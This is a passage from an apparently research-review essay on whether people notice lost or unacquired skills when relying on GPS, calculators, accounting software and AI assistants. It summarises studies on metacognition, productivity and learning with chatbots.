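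Dahmani and Bohbot also use the self-ratings to argue that GPS probably caused the decline. If people had turned to GPS because their navigation was getting worse, they reason, the heavier users should have felt their sense of direction slipping, and they did not. This argument assumes people can sense a decline, yet the same data supposedly show people failing to sense one. The self-ratings were also a poor guide to ability. Across the 50 drivers, they were unrelated to performance in one of the mazes. In the other, people who rated themselves highly learned faster but then made more mistakes when the researchers rearranged the choices.

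Later research has not settled whether GPS harms navigation. Miola, Muffato and colleagues (2024), in *GPS use and navigation ability*, reviewed 23 studies and combined the results of 18. GPS use was associated with slightly poorer knowledge of an environment (a correlation of −0.18) but had no significant relationship with finding one's way (0.07, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.41). The results on environmental knowledge also differed by method. All five studies that asked people how much they used GPS found that heavier users knew less about their environment. Of the six that had people explore a place with or without GPS, two found that people knew it better with GPS, two found the opposite, and two found no difference. The reviewers judged 69% of the studies to be at moderate to high risk of bias.

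One of the largest tests found no link between reliance on GPS and navigation skill. Yavuz, He and colleagues (2024), in *Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation*, had about 820 American adults steer a boat through the mobile game Sea Hero Quest, in which performance predicts how well people find their way in the real world. People who relied more on GPS, according to a questionnaire adapted from the Montreal study, took routes about as efficient as everyone else's. But the participants were 26 on average, and many may have had GPS for most of their driving lives. If they never developed much navigational skill, comparing them with each other would not reveal it, because few of them had grown up without GPS.

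Self-ratings show a more consistent pattern than test scores. In the review by Miola and colleagues, people who used GPS more tended to rate their sense of direction lower (−0.25). *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* (Morrissey, Jeffs and colleagues, 2025) found the same among 895 British and other drivers aged 65 and over, but the frequent users did no worse on tests of orientation and memory. Rating an ability lower without a measured deficit is the opposite of losing a skill without noticing.

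There are at least two possible explanations for the low self-ratings. *How is GPS used?* (2024) raises the possibility that people who depend on GPS do not exercise their own ability to navigate. Alternatively, people who lack confidence in that ability may use GPS more often. In either case, the ratings don't show whether users notice a change, because a driver who says "I have a poor sense of direction" may always have believed that.

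### Calculators

Most research on calculators concerns children who are still learning arithmetic. The worry is that they may fail to acquire the skill, rather than lose it as pilots might with autopilots. The relevant studies therefore compare children who learned with a calculator to similar children who learned without one.

Hembree and Dessart (1986) combined the results of 79 studies of calculator use in schools. In nearly every grade, average pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching got slightly better at pencil-and-paper maths. The exception was fourth grade (about nine or ten years old), where sustained calculator use seemed to hold back basic skills. Ellington (2003) combined 54 later studies. Pupils did better when they could use calculators in both lessons and tests. When the tests did not allow calculators, the results were mixed, but calculators had not hindered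 the pupils' skills.

The tests taken without calculators matter most here because the others measured assisted performance. They show that a tool can do part of a task without stopping people from learning to do that part themselves. But the pupils' teachers kept teaching arithmetic and their schools kept testing it, so the findings are weak evidence about adults who last did long division at school and have had a calculator with them ever since.

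Hembree and Dessart also found that pupils who used calculators had a better opinion of their own mathematical ability. That opinion could have been accurate, since many of them had improved, or they could have been taking credit for the calculator's work.

LaCour and colleagues (2019) asked whether people notice when a calculator is wrong. They gave college students an on-screen calculator programmed to show some false answers, and looked for signs of suspicion, such as redoing the sum or rejecting the result. Very few students became suspicious when the false answers were 15% too high. Students who were better with numbers were more likely to become suspicious.

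Accepting a wrong answer, like automation bias, does not by itself show that a skill has been lost, but the result does bear on whether people would notice such a loss. Spotting an obvious error could prompt people to ask whether they can still do the work, and most of these students did not spot one. Those with the weakest number skills were the least likely to get this prompt, although they had the most to learn from it.

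### Accounting software

The clearest case of people losing a skill without noticing comes from an accounting firm in Northern Europe. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues found it by accident while interviewing staff about automation in general, and reported it in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018). After more interviews there, they published a fuller account in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023).

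The firm kept accounts for other companies, including records of the value of their buildings, vehicles and machinery. Each year an accountant writes off part of the cost of such assets. In this country the amount written off in a company's books can differ from the amount on its tax forms. If nobody tracks the difference, it grows for years and becomes very hard to trace. In 2008 the firm bought software that calculated the write-offs and tracked the difference automatically, and filled in forms that looked like the tax office's own.

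The software worked so well that the accountants gradually withdrew from the task. One, whom the researchers call Sue, said that "you didn't have to think about anything at all". The accountants stopped checking the software's reports before sending them to the tax office, although they were legally responsible for the reports. When the tax office had questions, one accountant copied the software's suggested replies. Another recalled losing attention during internal training sessions because the software would already have accounted for any change in the law. The program could explain its calculations, but the accountants rarely looked at the explanations.

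In 2015 the firm replaced the software with a general accounting system that lacked these functions, and the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets. They asked for some of the old features, but could not say which ones they needed because they did not know everything the software had been doing. Months later, clients and the tax office asked about figures that did not match, and the accountants discovered that no one had been recording the differences between book and tax figures, a step they had not known existed. The firm had to call in consultants from the software's maker to repair the accounts.

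The managers had also missed the loss. The firm had made one accountant responsible for keeping up with the rules and passing them on to colleagues, but it did not require the others to attend outside training and never assessed their skills. That accountant left soon after the decision to drop the software. When the head of the unit asked where certain figures in a tax report came from, she was told they came from the software.

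Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss as two vicious circles. In the first, an accountant relies more on the software, sees no errors, becomes complacent and pays less attention to the task. Her skill fades, so the task becomes harder to do by hand and the software more attractive. In the second, the firm sees faster work and no complaints, so it has no reason to insist on training, and the accountants pay even less attention.

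The firm recovered. The accountants studied tax law and the old software's manual, and reconstructed the software's methods from past client records. Managers made workshops compulsory and had staff write their own instructions. By mid-2017 the accountants' skills were clearly improving.

The evidence that people forgot something they once knew rests on very few accounts. The researchers interviewed 16 people, but only three of those in the 2018 paper had used both the old software and its replacement. One of the three had not done this kind of accounting before the software arrived, so she had failed to acquire the skill rather than lost it. Nobody tested the accountants before or after, and they described their earlier confidence only once they knew how things had turned out. The two papers also differ on how long the firm used the software, with the first giving more than a decade and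 the second seven years.

Some of the difficulty may also have come from changes in the task. The tax rules changed every year, so an accountant who remembered everything she knew in 2008 would still have struggled in 2015. The result for her clients would have been the same as if she had forgotten the rules, but she would have been even less likely to notice, since what she remembered would still feel familiar.

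Still, this case gives stronger evidence than the research on pilots or drivers about whether people notice that they have lost a skill. The accountants told an interviewer that they had been unaware, and their behavior supports this. For months they submitted accounts with a step missing and did not ask for the function that performed it. They are unlikely to have done this if they knew what they had lost.

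### What carries over to AI?

The accounting software most resembles an AI assistant at work of the four, because it did mental work for years in an office where nobody was tested without it. The pilots kept their physical skills better than their mental ones, which adds to the concern about assistants that take over thinking. The calculator studies are more reassuring, but they come from schools, where teachers decided what children should still learn by hand. Pupils with a calculator also still have to decide which sum to do, whereas an AI system can read the problem, choose the method and write out the answer, so a pupil could hand in good work without practising any of those steps.

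Skill loss could be easier to notice with AI than with the accounting software. That software followed fixed rules and was almost never wrong, so the accountants stopped checking it. A language model makes less predictable mistakes, and a user who catches them gets both a warning and some practice. But the calculator experiment suggests that many users would not catch them. And as AI systems become more reliable, their users, like the accountants, will have less reason to check.

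Generative AI can also take over a wider range of skills than the earlier tools. In Scientific American, Rinta-Kahila calls it the first technology to automate various faculties of "thinking and interpretation". He contrasts it with GPS, which he says has eroded people's navigation skills, although the research on drivers does not support so strong a claim. This breadth could matter most when people try to regain a lost skill. The accountants lost one specialised skill and rebuilt it by reading regulations, working through old cases and explaining the rules to each other. Someone who had also handed the reading, reasoning and explaining to AI might find it harder to recover this way.

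AI researchers have made little use of this history. Žnidarič and colleagues mapped citations in research on the cognitive harms of digital technology and found almost no links between recent work on AI and work on older tools.

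## Do people using AI misjudge how well they are performing?

The accountants misjudged both their software and themselves, but nobody measured either error. Several teams have since measured how well people judge work they have just done, or are about to do, with AI. Most of these experiments concern performance with AI's help, and people who misjudge it make the same error as Anna, the hypothetical radiologist who overrated her work with AI but had lost no skill.

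### Logic problems with ChatGPT

The most detailed test comes from *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2025; published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in 2026). In its first study, 246 people in the United States answered 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test, with a ChatGPT window open beside each problem. They had to send ChatGPT, which ran a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, at least one message per problem.

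Participants who used ChatGPT got 12.98 problems right on average but believed they had got 16.50 right. Their average estimate was higher than anyone's actual score, since nobody in the group scored above 16. ChatGPT does seem to have helped them, because 3,543 people who took the same test without AI in an earlier study averaged 9.45.

Participants were not much better at judging their individual answers. Their confidence averaged 82 out of 100 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones. Metacognitive sensitivity, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, was 0.62 measured as the area under the curve, where 0.5 is chance. For 36 of the 246 participants, it was no better than chance.

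Participants may have overestimated their own scores largely because they overestimated ChatGPT's. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.65 over 100 attempts at the test, but participants guessed afterwards that it would have scored 17.74. In their written comments, 59% described relying heavily on it, often by pasting in the question and accepting the reply. Someone who submits ChatGPT's answers and thinks it gets 17 or 18 right will expect a similar score, whatever they think of their own reasoning.

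People who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly tended to overestimate their scores more. The correlation was weak in both studies (0.21 and 0.20). One explanation is that technical knowledge makes people trust AI too much. Another is that people who overrate their knowledge may also overrate their scores, since participants rated both themselves.

### Would they have done the same without AI?

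People overestimate themselves without AI too, so to show that AI contributes, an experiment has to find that they overestimate themselves *more* with it. The title of Aalto University's press release about the research, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, implies that AI is the cause. The first study could not establish this because its comparison group came from an earlier experiment by other researchers.

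The second study had its own comparison group. Fernandes and colleagues analysed the results of 452 people, of whom 245 used ChatGPT and 207 worked alone. They offered both groups a 50 pence bonus for guessing their scores accurately.

| | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Actual score out of 20 | 13.31 | 9.71 |
| Believed score | 17.13 | 13.62 |
| Overestimation | 3.82 | 3.91 |
| Metacognitive sensitivity | 0.62 | 0.61 |
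| Average confidence in right answers | 86 | 78 |
| Average confidence in wrong answers | 83 | 73 |

The two groups overestimated their scores by almost exactly the same amount. If anything, the people without AI overestimated slightly more. The paper also gives average scores for those who had and had not taken the test before, and these imply that the group without AI scored about 9.5, which would raise its overestimation to 4.1. Press coverage mostly missed this. *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025) mentions the comparison group but not how much it overestimated. Koch writes that the gap between actual and believed scores "widens" with AI, but the second study does not support this.

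The first study had seemed to show that AI roughly doubled the bias. Fernandes and colleagues estimated bias with a statistical model, on a scale where 0 means none. In the first study it was 0.45 with ChatGPT and 0.23 in the earlier sample without AI. In the second it was 0.63 with ChatGPT and 0.75 without. The two ChatGPT groups were fairly similar, so the conclusion changed mainly because the second group without AI was much more biased than the first. The researchers attribute the discrepancy to the second study being smaller and less precise, but the intervals for the two groups without AI (0.21 to 0.25 and 0.58 to 0.95) are so far apart that imprecision is unlikely to explain it. The groups probably differed in some other way. The second study is the better guide because it tested both groups under similar conditions.

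Fernandes and colleagues do not state that they assigned people to the groups at random. They also excluded 43 of the 250 people recruited to work alone but only 5 of the 250 recruited to use ChatGPT, mostly for finishing too quickly, so the group without AI may have been more careful. People who score 13 also have less room to overestimate than people who score 10, because the highest possible guess is 20. But the researchers used a statistical model that allows for that ceiling and still found no clear difference in bias.

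The equal sensitivity figures are also less reassuring than they look. Fleming and Lau warned that the same person appears more sensitive on an easier task. ChatGPT in effect made the test easier, so its users might have been expected to score higher, but they did not.

People were more confident in their wrong answers when they used ChatGPT, with confidence averaging 83, compared with 73 without it. This could matter at work even if people estimate their overall performance just as accurately with AI, because someone who feels sure of an answer is less likely to check it.

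### The Dunning-Kruger dispute

In 1999, Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that people with the lowest scores overestimated themselves most, while the best performers slightly underestimated themselves. They argued that recognising that one has done a task well takes much the same competence as doing it well. When chatbots became popular, many commentators predicted that AI would amplify this *Dunning-Kruger effect*. Koch considers that prediction too crude because people with little skill can now produce good work with AI, so their results no longer show how little they know.

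Psychologists also disagree about whether the original effect is real. Critics such as Gignac and Zajenkowski argue that it may be a statistical artefact. Suppose everyone guesses 13 out of 20, whatever they scored. People who scored 6 overestimate by 7 points, and people who scored 16 underestimate by 3. A graph of these guesses would show the classic pattern, even though weak and strong performers know equally little about how they did. But Jansen and colleagues found the effect again in the earlier study of 3,543 people.

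Fernandes and colleagues tried to get around the problem by splitting people's errors into two parts. *Bias* raises everyone's estimate. *Noise* weakens the link between a person's estimate and their skill, so that estimates bunch together. In their model, the share of problems a person thinks they solved is

Φ((θ + *b*) / σ),

where θ is the person's skill, *b* is the bias, σ is the noise, and Φ is a function that turns any number into a proportion between 0 and 1. If σ is 1, only bias is at work. If σ is above 1 and there is also a positive bias, the researchers count it as a Dunning-Kruger effect. They estimated σ at 1.78 and 1.53 in the two groups without AI, and at 1.01 and 1.13 in the two groups with ChatGPT. They concluded that the effect disappeared with AI.

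If we put the first study's figures into the formula, someone who scored 6 would guess about 9 with or without ChatGPT. Someone who scored 16 would guess between 14 and 15 without AI, but 18 with ChatGPT. The main change is that high scorers overestimate themselves too.

In the raw figures, low performers using AI overestimated their scores by more than high performers did, although Dolan reports that the amounts were similar. In the first study, the lowest-scoring group averaged 10.8 and guessed 15.3, 4.5 points too high. The top group all scored 16 and guessed 17.7 on average, 1.7 points too high. In the model, bias and the 20-point ceiling explain this difference without noise.

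Even if the effect did disappear, that would not show that weak reasoners had become better at judging their own performance. More than half of the participants scored 14, 15 or 16, close to ChatGPT's average, so a high score no longer showed that someone reasoned well. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that AI may have made people equally skilled at the task and equally unaware of how well they did.

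### Programmers who thought they were faster

People can also misjudge how much time AI saves them. METR, an organisation that tests the capabilities of AI systems, ran a randomised trial of this in early 2025 (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks in large software projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the programmer could use AI.

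Tasks took the programmers 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they believed it had done so by 20%.

The programmers were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longest. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times on tasks with AI and 0.59 on tasks without it. But they misjudged the effect of AI on those times, which they could not observe directly because nobody did the same task twice. Experts in economics and machine learning who had not taken part were even further off, predicting that AI would cut the time by 39% and 38% respectively. This suggests that the programmers' belief came partly from general optimism about AI, which they did not revise after using it.

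The programmers may also have mistaken easier work for faster work. Some told the researchers that working with AI was less tiring. Screen recordings showed that when the programmers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it prompting, waiting, reviewing the AI's output or doing nothing visible. Becker and colleagues found the evidence for this explanation inconclusive.

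The trial had only 16 programmers, and they worked on mature projects they already knew well, where AI was least likely to help. Their AI tools were also much weaker than those available now. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with 57 programmers, including ten from the first (METR, 2026). The returning programmers took 18% less time on tasks with AI and the new ones took 4% less, but both estimates were uncertain enough to be compatible with no effect.

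METR thinks even these figures are probably too low. Some programmers refused to join because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for that reason. One compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. The tasks AI helps with most were therefore the least likely to enter the trial.

More recent measurements suggest larger gains. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimated that seven of its staff did AI-assisted tasks 1.5 to 13 times faster than they would have without AI, and treated this as a rough upper limit on the benefit. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using the newer model Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. That pilot compared two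 AI models, so it doesn't measure the benefit over working without AI. Still, programmers who say today that AI makes them faster are probably right.

People who use AI may not know how much it helps them. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. When asked how much more value they produced, they gave lower estimates, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the programmers in METR's first trial, in 2025, had been. When METR published the survey in May, that trial was the only study it knew of that had compared people's beliefs about AI's benefit with measurements from the same people.

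### Simple tasks

Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, report a similar mistake about much smaller tasks. They ran three experiments with 2,691 people on tasks that take less than five minutes, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medalist. In one, some participants predicted how long the tasks would take, and others did them, alone or with a chatbot.

| Average time per task | Predicted | Actual |
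|---|---|---|
| Alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| With AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Time saved by AI | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People's predictions about working alone were accurate, and nearly all of the error was in their predictions about working with AI. On the easier tasks, people using the chatbot took ten seconds longer than people working alone. They may have forgotten to count the time spent writing the prompt, which was longer than the time spent waiting for and reading the reply.

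This result may not contradict the second study by Fernandes and colleagues, in which people were equally wrong with and without AI, because the participants were judging different things. Yu and colleagues asked people to forecast how long small tasks would take, which they can base on long experience. Few people have much experience of scoring themselves on law-school logic problems. It is quite possible that people know how fast they are without knowing how accurate they are.

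Using AI did not correct the mistake. In another of the experiments, people who had to do their first two tasks with AI chose it for 44.5% of the later ones, while people who had started alone chose it for 27.7%. Those who had started with AI were also less likely to agree that the later tasks would be quicker without it. People may also underestimate how often they use AI. In a separate experiment, participants said they would use it for 33% of tasks, but those who actually did the tasks used it for 47%.

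Different people made the predictions and did the work, so these experiments compare group averages and cannot identify any individual's error. They also measure the speed of typing into a chat window in 2026. A tool built into the page that needs no prompt could save as much time as predicted.

### Accepting wrong answers

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026) tested what happens when the AI makes a mistake, which asking people for one overall estimate does not reveal. In three experiments with 1,372 people, Shaw and Nave used puzzles that have an obvious but wrong answer, and secretly controlled whether the AI assistant answered correctly. Participants could choose whether to consult it, and did so on more than half of the puzzles.

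Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. In their first experiment, people were 25 percentage points more accurate than without AI when the assistant was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Using the assistant also made people more confident, even when its answers were wrong. In a later experiment, paying people for correct answers and giving them immediate feedback improved their performance, but their accuracy still depended on whether the assistant was right.

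The 15-point drop in accuracy is not evidence of skill loss. People without the assistant solved more of these puzzles, so many of those who accepted a wrong answer could presumably have found the right one had they tried. Relying on the assistant instead of using a skill they had is automation bias. An experiment lasting one session cannot show whether this leads to skill loss over years.

### What people thought they could do alone

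In their first study, Fernandes and colleagues asked participants before and after the test how many of the 20 problems they would solve without AI. The average estimate was 11.64 before and 11.61 after. Dolan's article does not mention these estimates, although they bear more directly on self-knowledge than the overestimated scores do.

Participants believed that they had scored 16.5 with ChatGPT and would have scored 11.6 without it, so they distinguished ChatGPT's ability from their own. This is some evidence against the idea that people judge their own ability by what they produce with a tool.

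This is not strong evidence. The test took about 42 minutes, which gave people little time to change a belief about themselves, and some may have just repeated their earlier answer. The average could also have stayed steady because some people raised their estimates while others lowered them. The experiment by Li and colleagues, in which an AI system's confidence influenced people's own, suggests the opposite.

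The estimate of 11.6 was probably too high, since people who took the test without AI averaged between 9.5 and 9.7. But it was closer than the 13.6 guessed by people in the second study who had just done the problems alone. The two groups answered different questions in different studies, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that working unaided may not give people a better sense of their own ability if they never learn their score.

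None of these studies measured whether people noticed a change in their unaided skill. The ChatGPT users never took the test alone, so their guess of 11.6 can't be compared with their own unaided scores. METR's programmers worked both with and without AI, but they judged only the difference in speed, and a programmer can misjudge that while knowing how skilled she is.

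## Do people who learn or practise with AI know what they can do without it?

Researchers who study learning usually let people practise with AI, then test them without it. Unlike the logic experiments with ChatGPT, these studies measure how well people perform unaided. If the researchers also ask people to judge their own ability, they can compare those judgements with the test scores.

Most people in these experiments were learning something new, so unlike the Polish endoscopists, they had little skill to lose. The risk for them is that they don't acquire the skill, so the relevant comparison is with people who learned without AI.

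### School mathematics

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran four 90-minute revision sessions in about fifty classes at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Their paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. In each session, a teacher went over a topic, pupils worked through practice problems, and then they sat an exam without books or laptops. Each exam question closely resembled a practice problem, and the practice and the exam both counted towards pupils' grades.

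Some classes practised with only their notes and textbook. Others had a chatbot built on GPT-4 that behaved much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third set had a guided tutor, the same model with instructions to give hints and withhold the full answer. Teachers had also supplied the tutor with correct solutions and common mistakes. The main analysis covered 839 of the nearly 1,000 pupils.

| Practised with | Practice score out of 100 | Exam score out of 100 |
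|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Open chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Guided tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The open chatbot raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. The guided tutor raised practice scores by 127% and made almost no difference to exam scores. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), which compares similar experiments, puts the open chatbot's harm at 0.19 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in pupils' scores. A comparison that the team had registered in advance, which did not adjust for pupils' earlier grades, gave a smaller loss of 3.5 points.

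When the researchers asked the open chatbot for the answer to each practice problem ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. But its faulty reasoning on a practice problem had no clear effect on pupils' scores on the matching exam question, so they had probably not absorbed its mistakes. Its arithmetic errors, which pupils should have been able to catch, hurt their practice scores about as much as its logical errors did. Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils were simply copying its answers.

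At the end of each exam, pupils rated how well they had done and how much they had learned. Those who had practised with the open chatbot did worse than those who had practised without AI, but gave themselves about the same ratings. Those who had used the guided tutor thought they had done better than the pupils without AI, although they had not. Bastani and colleagues call these perceptions overly optimistic.

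The survey is too imprecise to show whether pupils who used the open chatbot noticed their loss. Pupils with better past grades scored higher on the exam and also rated themselves higher. A rough calculation from those two relationships suggests that pupils who fully noticed a 5.4-point drop would have lowered their ratings by about 0.10 on the scale of the researchers' statistical model. The estimated change was a drop of 0.02, with a 95% interval from a drop of 0.17 to a rise of 0.13, which is compatible with pupils noticing all of the loss or none of it. There is better evidence that pupils with the guided tutor were too optimistic (their ratings rose by an estimated 0.13, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.24), but they had not lost anything.

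The survey's wording is another problem. Three of the five possible answers were "above average", "average" and "below average". Because everyone in a class had used the same tool, a pupil who compared herself with her classmates could correctly call herself average even if the whole class had fallen behind. Asking pupils how many marks they expected would have avoided this.

The researchers also asked how many minutes of exam time pupils would give up to have the AI's help. Compared with pupils who had practised without AI, users of the open chatbot offered 2.2 minutes more and users of the guided tutor 3.7 more. They seem to have known that AI would raise their marks, but someone can know that without realising that practising with AI has lowered the marks they get without it.

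### Learning a programming library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied programmers learning to use Trio, a package of ready-made code for running several operations at once. The research was part of a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic. All 52 participants programmed in Python every week, and none had used Trio. Anthropic describes them as mostly junior, though more than half had been coding for at least seven years.

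Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution, and the other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone with AI finished the second task, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time. The AI group was about two minutes faster on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to InfoQ (2026). The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code. The group without AI had run into more errors during the tasks, typically three compared with one, and had to work out the causes themselves.

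Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six groups:

| How people used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
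| Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had AI repeatedly find and fix faults | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

People who used AI to understand the code scored about as well as people who had no AI. But the groups were tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so those who used it to understand the code may have been more curious or better programmers to begin with.

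After the quiz, participants rated how much they had learned. The AI users gave lower ratings, which fits their lower scores. In written comments, one AI user admitted to getting lazy and not reading the introduction to Trio closely, and another wrote that "there are still a lot of gaps in my understanding". A third was surprised to have learned nothing deeper about one of the library's basic functions.

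So at least some people noticed, but the quiz may have made them notice. Few workplaces set such a quiz, and struggling through 14 questions about Trio gives people good evidence of what they don't know. Even with that evidence, the AI users found the quiz about as difficult as the others did, despite scoring 17 points lower.

A later, narrower experiment, *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026), tested how well programmers understand code they have just produced. The 35 participants, who were students, academics and professionals, wrote one short program themselves and produced another with an AI chat. They programmed significantly faster with AI. The experimenter then planted errors in both programs. Participants found 11% more of them in the code they had written themselves, and took 20% less time. Those who relied heavily on the chat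 and engaged little with the task understood significantly less.

Only 36% of the participants said they understood their own code better than the generated code. The rest may have been right about themselves, because a difference on average need not hold for every participant. Understanding a particular program is also different from being able to program, since a good programmer can forget a program they wrote last year.

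Both experiments used chat assistants, but many programmers now hand entire tasks to AI agents. Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which 54 students produced code with either an agent or a chatbot. The agent users did substantially worse on questions about the code they had produced. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than chat assistants do, because people don't have to work out what to ask.

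### After ten minutes of help

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found differences after only 10 to 15 minutes. Its three experiments, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension, involved 1,222 people recruited online. Some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar. For the fraction problems, it already had the solutions, so participants could type "answer?" to get the answer. After the practice problems, the AI disappeared without warning and everyone did three more problems alone. They could skip any problem without penalty.

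People solved more problems while they had AI than people working alone did, but fewer once it was gone:

| Unaided test | People analysed | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

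The first experiment probably overestimates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people who were bad at fractions could pass this check by copying from the AI. In the second experiment, they instead excluded people based on a short unaided test at the start. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

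In the second experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. They later solved 65% of the test problems. People who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as those who never had AI, and people who had AI but ignored it solved 89%. These groups had done about equally well on the initial test. But as with the programmers, people chose how to use AI, so this comparison can't prove that asking for answers caused the lower scores.

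The adults probably did not forget how to do fractions in ten minutes. They may have stopped trying, since their pay did not depend on their answers and working alone may have felt like a chore after having help. The people without AI were also better prepared, because they had just worked through 11 or 12 similar problems and seen the solutions to those they got wrong. Nobody knows how long the effect lasts, because Liu and colleagues tested people immediately.

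The team asked participants not to use AI on the final problems, but some may have used it anyway. In Shen and Tamkin's first two pilot studies, which recruited through a different platform from their main study, 25% to 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it. Shen and Tamkin could rely on their main results only because they checked screen recordings.

Liu and colleagues do not report asking participants how well they thought they could do without AI. They suggest, without testing it, that people who rarely work without AI never learn what they are capable of, which would make them less persistent and worse at judging their own abilities.

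### Writing

In *Coach not crutch*, Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result with cover letters. Participants edited a badly written letter and had a brief lesson on five principles of good professional writing. They then practised on a second letter and rewrote a third without AI.

The last experiment had 2,003 participants. Some practised with an AI writing tool, some practised alone, and some only read a letter that AI had improved. People using the tool wrote much better practice letters than people working alone, by 1.22 standard deviations. They also did better on the unaided test, by 0.34 standard deviations, even though they had made 74% fewer keystrokes during practice. People who had only read the improved letter did as well on the test as those who had used the tool. Among participants who returned a day later, both groups had kept their advantage over those who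 had practised alone.

GPT-4o graded the letters and could have favoured people who had picked up an AI's style. But Claude, a model from a different company, gave similar grades, and so did two human raters who checked a sample from an earlier experiment. Other people who compared pairs of letters were slightly more likely to choose the AI-trained writers for an interview. In a separate experiment, practising with AI improved the letters more than feedback from professional editors did, although readers making hypothetical interview offers did not prefer either group.

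Lira and colleagues described one of the experiments to people who had not taken part, and 64.7% predicted the opposite result. In a representative survey of young adults, most said that AI makes people lazier and less capable. In the experiment, people who practised with AI did put in less effort than people who practised alone, but they did not learn less.

The participants didn't notice their extra improvement either. In the experiment with 2,003 people, those who had practised with AI or read its letter improved more than people who had practised alone, but rated their learning and writing skill about the same. Kardas and O'Brien had found the reverse, that people who watched a skill being performed became more confident without a matching rise in performance. In the experiment with editors, however, the people who practised with AI correctly thought they had learned more than a third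 group, who had practised with Google.

Of the experiments here, Lira and colleagues' comes closest to testing whether people notice a change in their unaided skill. The researchers tested participants without AI before and after practice, and asked them how much they had learned. But the change was an improvement within a single session, and participants rated their learning before they took the final test. Like the Turkish pupils, they also could not see how they would have done with a different kind of practice.

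For the 2025 study *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 54 people with electrodes as they wrote essays over three sessions, each using ChatGPT, a search engine or no tool. Eighteen returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had used no tool wrote with it. The researchers reported that ChatGPT users had the weakest brain connectivity, remembered their essays worst and felt the least ownership of them. These effects did not fully disappear when those users wrote without ChatGPT.

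*Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Stanković, Hirche and colleagues, 2026) raises serious doubts about these results. By its calculation, the study needed about 159 people. Some comparisons between essay topics used two to four essays per group, and the study's paper gives contradictory accounts of which group quoted its essays more accurately in the last session. Weaker connectivity could also reflect a different strategy or lower motivation. People who used the search engine could quote their essays as well as those with no tool, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that more delegation leads to more harm.

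Even without these flaws, the study would be weak evidence about unaided skill, because remembering a sentence from an essay is not the same as being able to write one. The low sense of ownership may even reflect good self-knowledge, since, as Stanković and colleagues point out, people who felt an essay was less their own may have contributed less to it.

In 2025, Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun published experiments that compared learning about a topic from an AI model's summary with learning through web search. When participants then wrote advice for someone else, those who had learned from AI wrote sparser and less original advice. They also reported having learned less and felt less ownership of what they had learned, so they seem to have recognised at least some of the difference. But the experiments measured knowledge of a topic, not whether people had become worse at researching or writing.

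### Weeks and months of use

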